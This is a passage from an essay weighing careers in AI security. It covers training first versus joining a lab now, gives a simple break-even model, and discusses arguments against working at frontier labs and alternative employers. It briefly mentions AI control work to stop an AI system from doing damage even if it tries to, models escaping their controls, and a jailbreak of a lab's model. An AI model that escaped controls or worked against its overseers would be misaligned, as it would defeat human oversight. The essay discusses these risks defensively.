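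The reader responded that a consultancy could advise organisations on managing contractors, so relatively few people would need both security skill and knowledge of the cause. Someone else preferred one person inside each organisation with the power to make security decisions and responsibility for the results. Even then, only a few people might need both the skill and the knowledge, with many ordinary specialists supporting them.

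The objection is stronger now that labs can pay so much. Anthropic's hires from Netflix and the US intelligence community suggest that it can compete with the salaries that drew candidates away from Open Philanthropy. Even a professional who cares only about the lab's profits has a strong reason to prevent theft of its model weights. For much of the work, a good engineer from the ordinary job market is probably enough.

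Karnofsky thought AI companies might eventually be able to hire all the best security people, but at the time of the interview he considered this far off. He also argued that money couldn't buy good security quickly, because a company has to build its culture and practices years before it needs them. High salaries haven't yet made the labs secure against the best-resourced states, which supports his argument.

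Concern about catastrophic risk matters most when protecting the company and protecting the public call for different decisions. For example, a lab might have to delay a profitable project to prevent a theft that would mainly hurt people outside the company. Karnofsky hoped that security staff who cared about such harms would gain the credibility to influence such decisions. The Security Labs advert lists genuine concern about where AI is heading as the most important quality in an applicant, while the cloud security manager role requires only familiarity with AI safety ideas.

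Smaller employers can't rely on money as much. 80,000 Hours says that even nonprofits can pay about as much as other security jobs, but government pays less and frontier companies pay far more. If the labs hire most of the experienced people, the organisations that check on the labs may find it harder to recruit.

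## Whether to train first or apply to an AI lab now

In a 2023 profile for 80,000 Hours, Bloomfield advised people to spend their first few years wherever they would learn fastest. In its 2026 profile, 80,000 Hours puts less weight on preparation and tells people with security experience to start applying for AI security jobs right away, since their skills are scarce and they may get hired sooner than they expect. They can read about AI and meet people in the field while they apply.

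This advice follows from 80,000 Hours' view that AI is easier to pick up than security. Learning to think like an attacker takes practice, and the organisation doubts that AI specialists have the time. It adds that most leaders in AI safety have little hands-on security experience. Some don't notice when their ideas already exist in ordinary cybersecurity, so an experienced colleague can save them from reinventing those ideas.

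80,000 Hours gives beginners different advice. It still considers professional security experience extremely helpful before entering the field, but it suggests quicker routes for people who lack it. They can become expert in one narrow area, such as a method of verifying hardware, join a research fellowship such as MATS, Astra or SPAR, or work at a leading academic or research group. None of these is a job on a big company's security team, and specialising early goes against Bloomfield's preference for broad roles. 80,000 Hours suggests quicker routes because it considers the area "unusually time-sensitive", though it doesn't say how much time is left.

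*Software engineering*, a career review for 80,000 Hours (Hilton, 2022), gave similar advice to software engineers. It said they could probably apply directly to labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic if they could fix a bug in a major machine learning library, or add a feature to one, with a few weeks' work.

### A simple model

How much time is left matters a lot, as a simple model can show. Its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose security work at a lab will matter for another T years. Someone who joins today contributes an amount *a* each year. Someone who first trains elsewhere for k years contributes nothing in that time and a larger amount *b* each year afterwards. Joining now gives a total of T*a*, and training first gives (T − k)*b*. Training first wins when

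(T − k)*b* > T*a*, which is the same as T > k*b* / (*b* − *a*).

If training takes three years and doubles what the person can contribute each year, the two options break even when the work matters for six years. If it matters for only four years, training first leaves one year at the doubled rate, for a total of 2*a*, compared with 4*a* for joining now. If it matters for ten years, training first gives 14*a*, compared with 10*a*.

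The break-even point is nine years if training raises the yearly contribution by only half, but four and a half years if training triples it.

Nobody knows how long T is. Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that AI agents smarter than any living human might exist within a couple of years. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024) said the labs might succeed in building highly powerful general AI in the next few decades. On Benton's view, someone who starts three years of training now could finish after the most important period. But T is the time until one more security specialist stops making much difference, and that could be later than the arrival of very capable AI, which might make security work more important for a while.

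The model also gives every year equal value. Karnofsky says a company has to build good security years before it needs it, which suggests that the early years count for more and favours joining sooner.

The assumption that people learn nothing at the lab is less realistic. If a new recruit there also reaches the doubled rate after three years, they end up 3*a* ahead of someone who trained elsewhere, however long the work matters, because they did useful work while learning. With these numbers, joining now is better for any T unless the lab takes more than six years to teach what the large company teaches in three.

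The decision depends partly on who would teach the new hire. Anthropic has hired security leaders from Google and Netflix, and a junior person there might learn quickly if those people have time to help. Bloomfield warned that a small nonprofit may have nobody who can teach them. The case for training first is therefore stronger for someone who wants to join a small organisation than for someone with an offer from a large lab.

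The answer also changes if the lab would reject the person today, as is probably true of many beginners. They could then contribute nothing there until they improved, so training first is better if the work will still matter when they finish. Applying would show whether the lab would take them now, and it requires only some preparation and a few interviews, whereas training takes years. It therefore makes sense to apply first and decide about training afterwards, with an offer to compare or a rejection to learn from. The main exception is when an employer makes rejected candidates wait a long time to reapply, which applicants can check beforehand.

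### Clinton's comparison

Clinton commented on Hilton's review on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 and 12 February 2022, about 14 months before he joined Anthropic. The review had appeared there on 8 February. Hilton argued that skilled engineers would probably do more good by working directly on a problem than by earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Clinton, who was earning to give at the time, compared staying at a large technology company with joining an early startup run by people in effective altruism. He didn't compare either with working at an AI lab.

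He described his figures as intuitions rather than data. He guessed that such a startup had about a 20 percent chance of surviving its first five years and being effective. An engineer who left a large company, saw the startup fail and returned after two years would, he thought, be about $2 million worse off over a lifetime because of lost shares and slower promotion. He thought a top performer who stayed had a 40 to 60 percent chance of being able to donate more than $1 million a year in the last ten years of their career. He also gave them about a 70 percent chance of retiring at 50, after which they could work for good causes for little or no pay.

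These figures don't apply well to a lab. Hilton had already noted that top AI safety labs offered pay comparable to large technology firms, and Anthropic now pays experienced security staff very well. An engineer who tries a lab for two years may therefore lose little or no money. The plan to retire at 50 and then help would make a 22-year-old wait 28 years, so it also looks much worse if the important work is only a few years away.

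Clinton said that if he were 22 and about to graduate, he would give a startup three to five years to succeed before trying for a large company. Putting the mission-driven job first, with big tech as the fallback, is the reverse of the advice often credited to him. He also said that the choice would be hard, and that graduates shouldn't dismiss an offer from a large technology company in favour of a startup without thinking about it. He had no degree himself, so he said he couldn't speak about a graduate's situation from experience.

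### The risk of never leaving

Clinton also explained why people who plan to leave big tech often find it hard. Some can't bring themselves to give up the high pay, which he called "golden handcuffs". If a senior engineer is thinking of leaving, an executive may offer a project closer to the engineer's values. Donating can also make people stay. Clinton's first large annual donation felt very good, and the feeling came back every year, which he called a trap. But he said large companies make it easy to return if an outside job fails, which should make leaving less frightening.

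Another commenter on Hilton's review worried that people would overrate the good they could do in comfortable, technically interesting jobs at large companies. People in those jobs would find that mistake hard to notice, because there is nearly always more to learn.

In the ten-year example, training first was worth 14*a* and joining now 10*a*. If the person might never move to a lab, training first is better only if the chance of moving is above 10/14, or about 71 percent. The advantage also disappears if the planned three years of training turn into five. Anyone who trains first should therefore choose a date for applying to labs before starting, and keep to it even if a promotion is due.

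Moving to a lab doesn't end the problem, since labs pay very well and often reward staff for staying. In the 2023 version of its guide to working at AI labs, 80,000 Hours recommended at least 6 to 12 months of savings for any career path. It also suggested that people who couldn't afford to leave a lab should probably not join one.

### Whether to join a lab at all

The model so far is based on the assumption that a year of work at a lab does good. Some people think it does harm. If they are right, training first would only make the person's work there more harmful.

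The main argument against working at a frontier AI lab is that labs are racing to build systems that nobody yet knows how to control, and that most lab jobs speed this up. 80,000 Hours considers this argument powerful, and rejects the common defence that someone else would do the job anyway. A job offer suggests that the person would do the work better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, hiring them makes things worse.

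The argument has become more prominent in the past few months. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that key people still working at Anthropic had publicly endorsed the warning of Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September. Two weeks earlier, Benton had left the company's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He thought that competition pushed every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind were too serious.

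On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the founders of modern machine learning, argued that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of shipping the next model. He rejected the claim that an American company has to reach advanced AI before China or a less responsible rival, because he thought none of them was ready to build it safely. He accepted that there were real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. His alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He said that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

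Bengio addressed his letter to researchers, and security staff can answer it in a way that most researchers can't. If a lab is going to build a dangerous model anyway, the public is usually safer if nobody steals it, because a theft creates a second, unmonitored copy. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is, and contrasts this with working in communications. Zabel and Muehlhauser worry that the threat of theft could worsen the race, which is another reason to protect models from theft.

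Good security makes a lab more attractive to customers and governments, and can make it easier to justify training a more dangerous model. It also protects the lab's control of the model, and 80,000 Hours points out that whoever controls a secure and obedient AI system could use it to seize power. If a lab's leaders were the main danger, securing the model against everyone else might not help.

The reply is strongest for jobs that protect model weights or stop models from escaping their controls. It is much weaker for a job that mainly helps the sales team reassure customers. Applicants should find out which kind they would be doing, and notice if it changes. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for something else.

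### Employers outside the labs

People who accept the case against the labs can still work on AI security. Governments employ security specialists too, for example at Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither can match the labs' pay, so a good applicant may add more there than at a lab.

Research institutes such as RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology work on policy and on ways to check what AI developers are doing. The nonprofits Redwood Research and Palisade Research work on AI control, which aims to stop an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to. Another option is to work at a security firm, and 80,000 Hours names SL5, which helps frontier companies improve their security, and Irregular. Someone at such a firm can help protect several labs without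 joining any of them, though the firm still depends on the labs' business.

Experienced people could also start their own organisation. 80,000 Hours thinks that few security companies are working on AI control or on defence against state attackers, and lists Coefficient Giving's Navigators Incubator, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures as sources of support for founders. Beginners would probably do better to learn at an existing organisation first.

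Working at a lab can rule out some of these options. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may worry about a candidate's time at a lab, especially if the candidate still owns shares in it. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

### Three examples

A new computer science graduate who has never had a security job should apply to several kinds of employer at once, including fellowships and any junior openings at labs. Anthropic asks for at least five years of experience in its security adverts, so it would probably reject her for those roles, and the entry-level market elsewhere is poor. If she likes research, a fellowship is attractive because it lasts months rather than years and she would quickly find out whether she is good at research. A large technology company or a good security firm would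 prepare her better for running a lab's cloud security.

She shouldn't wait five years before applying to the labs again. If the work matters for only four more years, she would start too late to contribute. Applying every year would take her little effort, and she would find out sooner if a lab became willing to hire her.

An engineer who has spent five years in security at Google has already done the training. If another three years there would make him 20 percent more useful to a lab, the break-even point would be 18 years away, and few people who worry about AI would plan on having that long. He should apply now. If he has doubts about the labs, he could apply to SL5, Irregular or a government institute instead. He could also ask to move to a team that protects Google's own frontier models, but the objections to working at a lab would apply there too.

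If his five years were in general software engineering, the choice is closer. An internal move like Clinton's 18-month programme might double his value as a security engineer, and the break-even point would then be only three years. He could ask for the move and apply to labs in the same month, then take whichever he is offered first.

Finally, training at a large technology company would add little to the value of a senior government specialist who has spent 15 years defending classified networks against foreign intelligence services. 80,000 Hours lists national security experience among the most useful skills for AI security, and says that being able to get a security clearance keeps important options open. Labs need people like her to defend against states, because ordinary commercial practice is not enough. She can learn the necessary AI in her own time, although she may have to practise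 coding for the interviews.

Her harder choice is whether to leave government. 80,000 Hours described the response to a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable model (a way around its safeguards) as haphazard, and gave this as a reason for more experts to apply for government roles. A lab would pay her far more and let her work on the systems directly. But moving from a government institute to a lab later is probably easier than moving back, at least while she holds the lab's shares, so if the two jobs look about equally useful, she has some reason to take the government job first.
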